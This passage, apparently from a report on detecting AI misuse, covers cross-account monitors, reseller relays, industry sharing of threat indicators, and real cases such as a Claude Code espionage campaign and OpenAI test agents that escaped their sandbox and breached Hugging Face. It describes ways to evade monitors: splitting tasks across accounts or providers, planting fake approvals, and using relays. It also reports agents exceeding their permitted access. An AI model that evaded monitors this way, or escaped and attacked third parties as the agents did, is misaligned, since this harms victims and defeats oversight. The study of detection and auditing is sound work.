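Step 3 measures closeness with the dot product of two lists, which means multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. Suppose a new request has the embedding (0.8, 0.6), and two clusters have centres at (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The figures in this example are invented, and real embeddings are much longer.

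- closeness to the first cluster = 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.80
- closeness to the second cluster = 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96

With a threshold of 0.9, the request joins the second cluster, which already holds requests from three other accounts, with scores of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4. The system adds up the top three scores in the cluster and escalates if the sum exceeds 1.3. The sum was exactly 1.3 before the new request, which scores 0.5 and raises the sum to 1.4. The judge therefore reads all four requests together, although none of them would have caused much concern alone.

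This design keeps the delay small by comparing each request with cluster centres, which are far fewer than the earlier requests. Comparing it with every earlier request would take longer as traffic grew. About 99% of requests took roughly as long as under the standard monitor, and only the rest waited noticeably for the judge.

Brown and colleagues hid 50 attacks among innocent conversations, taken mostly from datasets of coding and web-browsing agents. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests.

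| Innocent conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Innocent conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Cross-account | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Cross-account | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | About 85% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Cross-account | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The cross-account monitor did better than the standard monitor at every comparable setting, but the improvement was modest compared with the headline result, in which standard monitors caught only 20% of such attacks. In this test, the standard monitor caught more than half. The two tests used different innocent traffic, so the 20% is not a general rate.

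The new monitor also detected misuse earlier. With 100 innocent conversations per harmful one, Brown and colleagues report that it took 25.4 harmful steps for the new monitor to detect misuse and 37.2 for the standard one, a reduction of about 32%. These figures are for the slowest detections (probably the 99th percentile), not typical ones.

Brown and colleagues report that the monitor's lead narrows as innocent traffic grows. The table doesn't show by how much, because it gives the results for the two traffic levels at different false positive rates. A large provider would have far more than 100 innocent conversations for each harmful one, so the lead could be even smaller there.

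False alarms would be a serious problem at that scale. One test stream had 27,200 innocent conversations, so a false positive rate of 1.47% means about 400 wrongful refusals. Clustering by content may also be unfair to particular groups. A hundred students working on the same security exercise would send similar, slightly suspicious requests from a hundred accounts, which is the pattern the monitor is meant to detect. The test didn't measure this because its policy forbade such exercises. According to the judge's instructions, the policy may block legitimate defensive work.

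Six testers who fully understood how the monitor worked then spent two months trying to beat successive versions of it. They made over 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user identities. Changing the vocabulary could spread one attack across neighbouring clusters, so the team made the monitor check several related clusters. Ambiguous requests also stayed in memory too long and caused false alarms, so the team added the duplicate removal and ranking in step 4.

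Some testers planted fake approvals in their text to mislead the judge, but the monitor still caught 528 of 644 such sessions (82%). To the team's surprise, it also caught ordinary jailbreaks. People who write jailbreaks try many variants, often under new identities, and the variants end up in the same cluster. The monitor flagged more requests as related activity built up in other sessions, but longer conversations made little difference beyond a certain point. The team concedes that an attacker who works very hard to disguise each part can still complete some of the task undetected.

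### Resellers and relays

The cross-account monitor can refuse a request without identifying the sender. But a provider needs to identify the sender to stop them from coming back, and relays obscure who they are.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) studies unofficial resellers, which it calls shadow APIs. A provider can recognise each official customer by their key. A shadow API sends all its customers' requests under its own key, even though official terms forbid reselling keys. Customers use these services because providers block some countries and charge prices that students and individual researchers can't always afford. Many customers therefore break a provider's rules without intending to harm anyone.

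A relay that sends all its customers' requests through one account mixes their histories together, as a company's shared credential does. A relay that rotates between accounts also splits each customer's history across them. Suppose a relay assigns requests at random to 100 accounts, and one customer sends 30 parts of a forbidden task. On average, those parts would reach 100 × (1 − 0.99^30), or about 26, accounts. About 22 of these would hold only one part, mixed with other people's requests.

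*Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines the software behind some of this trade. The researchers searched GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, for projects that turn free access to a chatbot or coding assistant into an API for other programs. They found 513 projects that drew on 64 AI services, and 93% of the projects dated from 2026. They traced 1,588 routes through these projects from an incoming request to an AI service and back.

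On 304 of these routes (19%), the software could choose or rotate between several accounts. On 287, it adapted the details a program uses to identify itself to the service, which makes request metadata a less reliable signal. One project used ChatGPT's anonymous access, so there was no registered account or payment to trace. Another, which the cloud company Vercel had reported earlier, turned the restaurant chain Chipotle's customer-support chatbot into a back end for coding tools. The chatbot's model supplier would presumably have seen only Chipotle as the customer.

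Of the 62 services whose terms Hou and colleagues could read, 58 prohibited at least one of these practices. The study counted projects on GitHub rather than traffic, and three-quarters of them had fewer than ten stars, GitHub's measure of interest. It therefore shows that the tools are easy to find, but not how many people use them or for what.

Stripe, which sells fraud prevention, suspected that 7.4% of customer sign-ups at the AI companies it analyzed involved one person with multiple accounts. Stytch, which also sells fraud prevention, described attackers who opened thousands of accounts at the coding service Kilo Code to claim free credits, then resold the accounts or routed other people's requests through them.

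Relays also make the customer's own records less reliable. A relay decrypts each request before forwarding it, so it can read the text, change it or choose another model, and the customer can't see what it sends on. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. They compared each relay's answers to factual questions with answers from the official service. In the first round, the answers differed notably at seven of the ten cheap relays and two of the ten that charged the official price or more. With so few relays, the difference between the price groups could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

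Changed instructions or settings could also cause these differences, so they don't prove that a relay substituted another model. They still complicate an investigation, because if the insurance company finds that an employee used a relay to reach "Claude", the model's name on the bill doesn't prove that Anthropic received the requests.

Five relays also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service for identical requests. Wu and colleagues couldn't tell whether the relays had added hidden text or counted tokens differently. Added text could affect detection by making unrelated customers' prompts look as if they shared a template.

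The sample wasn't random. It left out relays that accept only cryptocurrency, which people with something to hide may prefer. The team also couldn't tell whether a relay stores its customers' conversations. If it does, it may be the only party with both the text and the customer's payment details, but the provider has no easy way to make it hand them over.

### What one provider cannot see

When an actor uses several providers, each has only an incomplete record of what the actor did. The birthday cake from the Magnet example had five components and an alarm threshold of 80%. Suppose the user gets the sponge recipe and oven timings from one provider, and the icing recipe and greeting from another. Each provider's inventory is at 40%, so neither raises an alarm, even though the user has 80% of the components in total.

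The online monitor has the same limitation, because it clusters only traffic from the provider that runs it. Even requests to a single model can be split between companies. For example, the proxy networks that Anthropic described spread their requests over Anthropic's own API and third-party cloud platforms that offer Claude.

Sometimes the company that ends up using a model's outputs has no account with the model's provider. According to the Free Press Journal, Anthropic claims that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, trained on Claude transcripts bought from data vendors. Anthropic could at most have linked the vendors' accounts, since the sale took place outside its platform.

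### Sharing indicators between companies

Providers can narrow this gap by sharing indicators, which are details that another company can search for in its own records, such as a network address or a recurring phrase in prompts. Anthropic said in February that it was sharing technical indicators of distillation with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities.

The main formal arrangement is a voluntary agreement from March 2025 between the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) names six participants: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They may share information about:

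- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks;
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them, including who is behind them and how they work;
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update from February 2026, reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and details of security vulnerabilities. Recipients may use shared information only for listed safety and security purposes, which include detecting threats and improving their monitoring of misuse. The Forum says the exchange has led to concrete improvements but gives no count of accounts or campaigns that members found through it.

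In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also using the Forum to detect distillation. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Anthropic, Google and the Forum declined to comment.

These categories cover model theft and catastrophic risks better than everyday crime. Someone who writes scam letters with a paid account has not gained unauthorised access, and the letters are not a large-scale danger, so a provider might conclude that the agreement doesn't apply. Indicators also do little to reveal a task split across providers. A shared address can show that two accounts belong to the same network, but the providers would have to combine information about what each had supplied to discover that the user now has 80% of what the task requires.

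Confidentiality also limits information sharing between companies. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will withhold information if sharing it exposes them to legal liability, regulatory penalties or a competitive disadvantage. It particularly advises against rules that would require companies to report to a regulator when they voluntarily share information with other companies.

The companies are also rivals, and competition law restricts what rivals may agree on. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern within AI companies that working together on safety could attract antitrust investigations, and cites Anthropic's request for official guidance. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reported that the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission had withdrawn their guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors and were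 asking for comments on what new guidance should cover.

A company can ask either agency for its view of a specific plan, but according to Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, an answer often takes months. A proxy network can replace its accounts much faster. Lawfare, a similar publication, suggests that Congress could protect safety cooperation by law, perhaps modeled on the existing antitrust exemption for sharing cybersecurity information.

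ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, raises the opposite concern, that a defensive alliance of AI companies could become a front for an illegal cartel. This is hard to dismiss in the case of distillation, because the companies have a financial reason to stop it even if it endangers no one. According to Bloomberg, US officials estimate that unauthorised distillation costs American AI companies billions of dollars in annual profit. Sharing lists of stolen card numbers probably does little harm to competition, but jointly deciding which customers to refuse would be much closer to what competition law is meant to prevent.

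Coverage is also incomplete. Just Security points out that the Forum's members do not include SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, or any start-ups or smaller companies. In February the Forum said it planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier model developers. Until that happens, an actor whom all six members have identified can open an account with a company that was not warned.

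## Who noticed real cases, from what evidence, and how late?

Most of the detection rates given so far come from tests in which researchers planted the misuse and knew where it was. In real cases, nobody has a complete list of the misuse to check against, and the first person to notice it may have no connection with the enforcement point that failed.

"How late" can also mean how long it took someone to notice that something was wrong, to work out that an AI system was involved and whose it was, or to tell the people affected. A company may do one of these quickly and another slowly.

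### Misuse by people

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations and broken into a small number of them. The operators got past the model's training to refuse such work by splitting it into tasks that looked harmless alone and telling the model that it was doing defensive testing for a security company.

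According to Anthropic, the operators' sustained activity eventually led to their detection in mid-September. The company spent about ten days working out the extent of the campaign, banning accounts as it found them and informing affected organisations.

The table compares this case with two pieces of malware described earlier, SesameOp and HONESTCUE.

| Case | Check that failed | Who noticed first | Evidence | Delay |
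|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude Code (2025) | The model's refusals | Anthropic, the provider | Sustained activity in its own records | Two months from detection to publication |
| SesameOp (2025) | Content checks, which had no readable text to judge | Microsoft's incident responders, inside the victim's systems | Altered programming tools and unusual files | Attackers had been inside for several months |
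| HONESTCUE (reported February 2026) | Checks on single requests, because the prompts read like ordinary programming | Google's threat analysts | Samples of the malware | Apparently still a proof of concept |

Whoever had the most distinctive evidence noticed first. In the espionage case, the evidence was a long series of requests that only the provider could read together. A victim might have detected the break-in but would have had little chance of learning that Claude had been used to carry it out. SesameOp left almost nothing for a provider to recognise, but it left files on the victim's computers. Likewise, the security company ESET, which had no part in running Gemini, was the first to identify PROMPTSPY, an Android program that takes its instructions from Gemini.

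HONESTCUE is a mixed case because Google both provides Gemini and employs the analysts.

None of these discoveries started from a customer's gateway log, but this is weak evidence against gateways because a company that catches an employee this way has little reason to publish it. The espionage report and Anthropic's later accusations about distillation each came from the only party that could read the accounts involved.

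### The Hugging Face breach as a detection timeline

The best-documented case happened in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the site that hosts models and datasets, apparently to find solutions to the test. Nobody had told them to do this, so the case involves no human misuser, but it is still useful evidence about detection because both companies published their dates.

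The OpenAI entries below come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about activity in the research network. On-call staff trace it to a hacking evaluation and advise that the run need not stop |
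| 5 July | After an outage, another alert leads responders to an internal server that agents have taken over. OpenAI takes it offline |
| 7 July | Hacking evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing which model was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
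| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to unexpected behaviour by agents on its own systems, with no known link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds the link and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |

OpenAI identified its own agents nine days after the break-in began and four days after the victim announced it. The June alert came two weeks before the break-in.

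News reports drew different lessons from these dates. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) emphasised that inadequate monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focused on the June alert, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* focused on what an OpenAI team had noticed in May.

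Both lessons seem right, and they apply to different weeks. In June the tool worked, but the people who read its alert misjudged it. A hacking evaluation is meant to produce traffic that looks like an attack, so the alert was probably easy to explain away. In July the two dated alerts came on the 5th and the 19th, and neither fell on a day of the break-in.

Information also failed to reach the right people within the company. One team had seen the message board in May, and the responders of 27 June had come across it too. But when the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents dealt with the outage in early July, they didn't know about the board or understand the significance of the agents' messages. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

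How staff classified the problem may also have mattered. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company first treated the breach mainly as a security issue, and only later as a case of models resorting to forbidden strategies to solve hard tasks. Someone investigating a security breach will ask which machine is compromised. The message board was much better evidence of what the agents were trying to do, which is what someone looking for misbehaving agents would ask.

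### How the victim detected it

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to a system that collects security records from across the company and uses a language model to separate real signals from daily noise. Several signals together exposed the intrusion. The post, published on a Thursday, dates the detection to "earlier this week", which suggests it came about two to four days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on Saturday 11 July. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, so the weekend may have added to the delay.

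The investigators then tried to analyse the attack log with a language model, but the first commercial models they tried refused. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers, and says it finished in hours what would usually take days. The refusals were false positives at the providers' enforcement point, and they obstructed detection of the activity the filters are meant to prevent.

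The analysis covered more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face's later reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), contains 17,613 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face's own logs could not have shown all of them, because the earliest took place on a third party's system that the agents used as a base. Investigators also recovered the agents' logs from that base, according to *Dead drops in public*, an SC Media article by a threat-intelligence firm.

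The same firm's automatic monitoring had catalogued 544 objects that the agents left in two public repositories, and retrieved 510 of them. The objects included stolen files and command output. They were uploaded over about eight and a half hours of a campaign that lasted around 108 hours. So an outsider was collecting direct evidence during part of the attack, but the firm doesn't claim that anyone was alerted.

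### How two sets of records identified the agents

Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous agent was responsible, but not who ran it. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts and didn't know that there was a victim. Identification depended on three matches between their records:

- On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that they had preserved from an outside storage account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials because an intruder had taken them.
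- The name of an OpenAI server appeared in Hugging Face's investigation.
- The same outside storage account appeared there too.

This is reconciliation between two companies. A matching credential is much stronger evidence than the shared addresses and payment cards that link accounts, because two parties are very unlikely to hold the same long secret by coincidence. It isn't conclusive, because the agents had found some Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public internet, where other people could have found them too. OpenAI writes that the matching credentials raised the possibility that the companies were investigating the same incident, and that the server name and the account strengthened the connection.

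Luck played a part in the timing. The alert of 19 July concerned what agents had done to OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI says this activity was not part of the events that led to the breach. Without it, OpenAI might not have examined the storage account that week. If Hugging Face had said nothing, OpenAI would have had the stolen credentials but known less about what had been accessed with them. Hugging Face might eventually have traced the agents behind the breach through the server name without OpenAI's help.

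Outsiders can check only some of this chronology. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour, but OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. Both the sighting in May and the discovery on 20 July fall outside that period.

### Two other cases of unauthorised acts by agents

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, without authorisation. OpenAI knew about it in August, and the Australian government heard in September.

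On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during evaluations. Anadolu Agency reported that the evaluations were misconfigured and dated back to April.

| Unauthorised act by agents | When it happened | When the developer knew | When others knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face detected it by 16 July |
| Access to the Medicare portal | June | August | The government in September |
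| Breaches of three organisations | From April | By 30 July | The public on 30 July |

In the Medicare case, the developer knew before the government did, which reverses the order of the Hugging Face case. Months or weeks passed before OpenAI knew, and again before the government did. Better monitoring could shorten only the first delay, because the second depends on how a company investigates, whom it decides to tell, and what the law requires.

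In the Anthropic evaluations, nearly four months passed between the first breach and publication, which is the longest the breach could have gone unnoticed. Anthropic presumably spent some of that time investigating, so the delay before anyone noticed was shorter.

In all three cases the developer had a great advantage over a provider looking for misuse by customers, because it was running its own agents in tests it had designed and could read everything they wrote. Even so, OpenAI took weeks or months to learn about the Medicare access.

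### OpenAI's monitoring after the breach

OpenAI had monitors for misbehaving models before July but wasn't running them in the evaluations where the breach began. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language article, reports this admission from OpenAI's 29 October post, *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). The new monitoring system covers far more of OpenAI's work and has four automatic layers before a human responds. The later layers are more expensive to run than the early ones and process less material.

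1. **Activation probes.** Small classifiers look for worrying patterns in the numbers that a model computes internally while it works. OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible and accepts many false alarms.
2. **A reviewer.** A language model reads the agent's recent conversation, its written reasoning and its use of tools.
3. **An investigating agent.** This can read the agent's whole history and run code in isolation to reconstruct what happened. One version looks for cases that need intervention, and another for behaviour that researchers should study.
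4. **Automated investigation.** For sensitive work, the system compares the transcript with network logs and other technical records before it decides whether to alert a person.

(OpenAI numbers the layers from 0 to 3.)

The last layer is checking independent records against each other. For example, a transcript may contain a claim that the agent only ran a local test, while the network log shows a connection to an outside server.

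In Diario TI's account, the network comparison comes last and examines only cases that earlier layers have passed on. It can confirm or dismiss a suspicion, which should reduce false alarms, but it can't find cases that those layers dismissed. Suppose, for illustration, that the first three layers passed on 95%, 90% and 90% of the real cases that reached them. Only about 77% (0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9) would reach the network comparison. To catch agents whose transcripts look innocent, a company would have to start from the network log and look for connections that no transcript explains.

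OpenAI partly compensates for this at the first layer by also passing on a random 5% of the traffic that the probes did not flag, because it isn't yet sure that they detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.

The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the system now covers every reinforcement learning run (training through rewards) and every evaluation for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, along with all internal use of the coding tool Codex. This wider coverage may matter more than the layers. OpenAI's technical report claims that the guardrails already in use in its products would have flagged the Hugging Face incident as unsafe. If so, the main problem was that adequate guardrails existed but were not running where the incident happened.

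The design also doesn't transfer easily to misuse by customers. OpenAI can compare its own agents' transcripts with its own network logs, but when an employee of the insurance company uses a chatbot for a forbidden purpose, the provider has the conversation and the insurer has the network log. An adjusted version of the monitoring covers part of OpenAI's external traffic, but the comparison in the last layer would need the customer's records.

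### Why a replay of a known case is weak evidence

OpenAI tested the new monitors on the recorded behaviour of the agents from July. The Tribune reports that the system would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI believes this would have left time to stop them. Diario TI notes that OpenAI did the reconstruction itself and that nobody has published an independent validation.

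The replay shows that the agents' behaviour left evidence in the records that a monitor can recognise, so the earlier failure wasn't due to a lack of traces. But the replay is much less informative about the next incident.

OpenAI built the monitors after studying this case and may have adjusted them, on purpose or not, until they caught it. Detectors can do much worse on unfamiliar cases. For example, the detector that Tavakkoli and colleagues tested missed nearly all attacks of types it wasn't trained on.

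Even without any such adjustment, one incident is a very small sample. If a monitor catches each new incident with probability r, independently of the rest, its chance of catching n incidents in a row is rⁿ. A monitor that catches only half of all incidents would still catch a single test incident half the time. To be 95% confident that recall is at least 90%, OpenAI would need its monitor to catch 29 unrelated incidents in a row, since 0.9²⁹ is about 0.047. The hundreds of agents in the July attack don't count as separate tests, because they shared information and copied each other.

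Replaying an attack also doesn't measure the false positive rate. A monitor that raised an alert every half hour, whatever the traffic, would have passed this test. A monitor's value depends on how many alerts it produces with the same settings in ordinary weeks, and on whether responders still take them seriously.

The replay also leaves out the people who respond to alerts. The real alert came on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, compared with 30 hours in the reconstruction, and staff let the evaluation continue. An alert with better evidence would be harder to dismiss, which is a good argument for the investigating layers, but a replay can't show what a tired person on call would have decided.

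A real incident in September is better evidence, because the event was new to the monitors and staff acted on the alert. During a training run, a model found a way to reach the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused frontier reinforcement learning while it strengthened the safeguards. This is still a single success, and an escape to the internet resembles the kind of case that had prompted the upgrade.

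OpenAI's post lists tests besides the replay, including simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic and red-teaming. These can address some of the objections if the testers invent tactics the designers didn't expect. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats external validity (whether a test result holds under other conditions) as an issue for the company's fixed tests of known risks.

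### Published cases and undetected misuse

A case becomes public only if somebody notices it, recognises the part that AI played, and decides to disclose it. The number of published cases is therefore a product:

published cases = actual cases × share recognised × share disclosed

Only the left side is known, and very different worlds can produce the same figure, as this invented example shows.

| | Actual cases | Share recognised | Share disclosed | Published cases |
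|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 50 | 80% | 50% | 20 |
| World B | 4,000 | 5% | 10% | 20 |

Readers of published reports can't tell whether detection works well or very badly. A rise in published cases is just as hard to interpret, because it could come from more misuse, better detection or a new willingness to disclose cases.

The same problem distorts comparisons of who notices first, and victims are probably underrepresented among the recorded discoverers of AI misuse. AI providers regularly publish threat reports about what they find in their own records, so they look like frequent discoverers. A victim who discovers a break-in usually can't find out whether the attacker used a model, and may report it as an ordinary hack or not at all. Hugging Face recognised an AI agent partly because thousands of actions came faster than any person could have performed them, but someone who receives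 a scam letter has only that letter, which looks the same whether a person or a model wrote it.

Published cases also make delays look shorter than they are. Suppose ten people misuse a system, and investigators notice five of them after 1, 3, 7, 9 and 60 days (invented figures). The median delay in the published cases is seven days, but that leaves out the other five people, who have gone unnoticed for as long as anyone has been watching. The delays of a few days in the Hugging Face case may also be unusually short because the agents made no lasting effort to avoid notice. A patient person who sends a few requests a week would be harder to catch.

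Disclosure is also biased. When only the developer knows about a case, as with the Medicare portal in August, it controls when the case becomes public. OpenAI had little choice about disclosing the Hugging Face breach, because the victim had already announced it.

To estimate the rate of undetected misuse, someone has to check activity that raised no alarm. OpenAI could do this for its own agents with the random 5% that it passes to its second layer. Suppose the probes leave 100,000 conversations unflagged, and the later layers find three real cases in a random 5,000 of them (again invented figures). That sample is a twentieth of the total, so we would expect about 60 real cases among all the unflagged conversations. If the probes had correctly flagged 140 others, they would have caught 140 of 200 real cases, a recall of 70%.

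If a check of 5,000 conversations found no cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.06% (at 95% confidence), or up to 60 cases in the 100,000. These estimates also assume that the later layers can detect misbehaviour in the conversations they check. A permitted request made for a forbidden purpose would appear as harmless in the random sample as it did in the first check.

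## What can independent auditors see, and what limits them?

A company can estimate how much misuse its monitors miss by sampling its own unflagged traffic, but outsiders have to trust the result unless independent auditors check it. How useful that check is depends on what the company lets the auditors see and publish.

### From published documents to live systems

Some auditors work only from public material, while others read a company's source code and examine its running systems. An auditor with deeper access usually has the shallower kinds as well. The table is deduced from what each kind of access includes.

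| What the auditor can examine | What it can establish about missed misuse | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Published reports and the public product | Which forbidden test requests get through | What real customers did |
| Special versions of the model, and the company's written answers | What a misuser could achieve if the safeguards failed | Whether the answers are true, and what customers did |
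| Logs of requests, alerts and connections | Actual cases that the monitors didn't flag, and roughly how many | Activity that no log recorded |
| Staff interviews | Which alerts people saw and dismissed, and why | What nobody noticed |
| Source code and live systems | Which traffic never reaches the monitors | Misuse on other companies' systems |

*Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (MINT Research, 2026) describes a more formal scheme from AVERI, an auditing organisation that the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched in January 2026. AVERI's founding framework defines four "AI Assurance Levels".

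Tests of the public product show what a filter could miss, but they involve no real customers. They also lose value if the company knows the test requests in advance, because it can tune its filter to them. MINT Research quotes three Google DeepMind researchers on an evaluation in which Google can't see the evaluator's prompts. The researchers expect the guarantee that prompts stay hidden to matter most for cybersecurity tests and for evaluations by government bodies.

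METR (2026) had the next level of access when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI provided the finished model, a version labelled "railfree", the models' raw written reasoning, and updated answers to a risk questionnaire. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post. This kind of access is suited to measuring a model's abilities, but it can't reveal whether a customer used them to defraud anyone.

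An auditor who has logs can look for real cases of misuse. At the insurance company, the auditor could compare the flow log with the gateway's log, or have an independent reviewer read a random sample of the requests that raised no alarm. Logs are harder to interpret when several AI agents share a task. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an Australian government publication, warns that no single log holds the whole chain of reasoning in such cases, so a reviewer who understands every entry may still not understand what the system did.

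According to the same publication, a model's written reasoning doesn't always match the strategy it follows. An auditor should therefore give more weight to records of what an agent did than to its explanation.

Auditors can learn things from staff that logs don't record. The record of OpenAI's alert on 27 June would show that someone closed it, but only the people on call could explain why the activity looked harmless. Interviews can also establish who was responsible. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes a study in which researchers at Oxford and SaferAI assembled a picture of a typical AI developer from the public documents of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Those documents named no owner for several duties, including the power to pause or restrict a model. Someone inside each company may well hold these duties, and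 an auditor who can talk to staff could find out quickly.

The same study reported that human reviewers tend to accept the explanation an agent submits with its code. Auditors risk doing the same if they start from the company's own account of an incident, which is a good reason to read the raw records first.

### Two researchers inside OpenAI

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, each embedded one researcher at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could examine internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and they used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building.

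The pilot concerned OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents, so it is evidence about detection, not about misuse by customers. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reports the researchers' estimate that the system could examine only 75% to 94% of the traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or models at least as capable, so some agent activity could have gone unmonitored.

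OpenAI's own figure sounds much better: Help Net Security reported in June that the company claimed to monitor about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. The two figures are compatible because coding is only part of what agents do. But someone who read only OpenAI's figure could easily have assumed that almost everything was monitored, and measuring the rest required access to the company's systems.

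A monitor can't catch misbehaviour in traffic it doesn't receive, so its coverage limits its recall. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of the misbehaviour in the traffic it receives (an invented rate), and misbehaviour is equally common in the rest. It would catch 60% of all misbehaviour with 75% coverage, and about 75% with 94% coverage. These figures would be lower if an agent or a person sought out the unmonitored part.

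OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary and to let OpenAI redact sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, they couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. UA.News' *Evaluators find OpenAI monitoring system vulnerabilities*, which relays CNBC's reporting, says the pilot was never meant to make OpenAI's monitoring fully transparent to the public.

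OpenAI said it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes. They assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it during their visit. The pilot is therefore good evidence that outsiders with deep access can find gaps, but it's weak evidence of how well the monitoring works now. The evaluators tested what agents could do in principle, so their findings don't show that any agent had exploited the gaps.

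### Limits on the Hugging Face investigation

The investigation of the Hugging Face breach had a different purpose and terms. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They had planned two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice because the initial data had gaps.

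OpenAI also set the period under review. The report's scope begins on 26 June, but according to Fortune, OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. A fixed window seriously limits detection because an auditor cannot find out whether the same behaviour occurred in other weeks.

The investigators concentrated on what the agents did and how they worked together. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* covered why the safeguards had failed, and the company engaged advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. The information most relevant to missed detection therefore came mainly from OpenAI, whose own detection had failed. METR had called for independent investigations into root causes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

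Even the agreed period contained too much material for three people to read. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, count about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and about 1.2 million file fragments from the agents' message board. The investigators gave much of the reading to AI models, which they described in their report as often unreliable. They relied mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a minor part in the incident. They also couldn't run new tests on the model mainly responsible, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

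Using AI also made the investigators dependent on OpenAI in another way. They used about $400,000 in API credits and had to ask the company to raise their limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million and then 400 million. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* quotes METR's statement that it took no payment from OpenAI for the assessment. That removes one conflict of interest, but auditors are not fully independent of a company if they need its permission to read faster.

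The editorial terms were better than in the pilot. METR could state that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report said otherwise. Readers still couldn't see the redacted text, but they had an outsider's judgement of whether it mattered.

### When does the chance of an audit deter misuse?

An audit can also prevent misuse if people expect it. Suppose a person gains G from a forbidden act that nobody detects, loses R if somebody does, and faces a probability p of detection. If obeying the rule is worth 0, the expected payoff from breaking it is:

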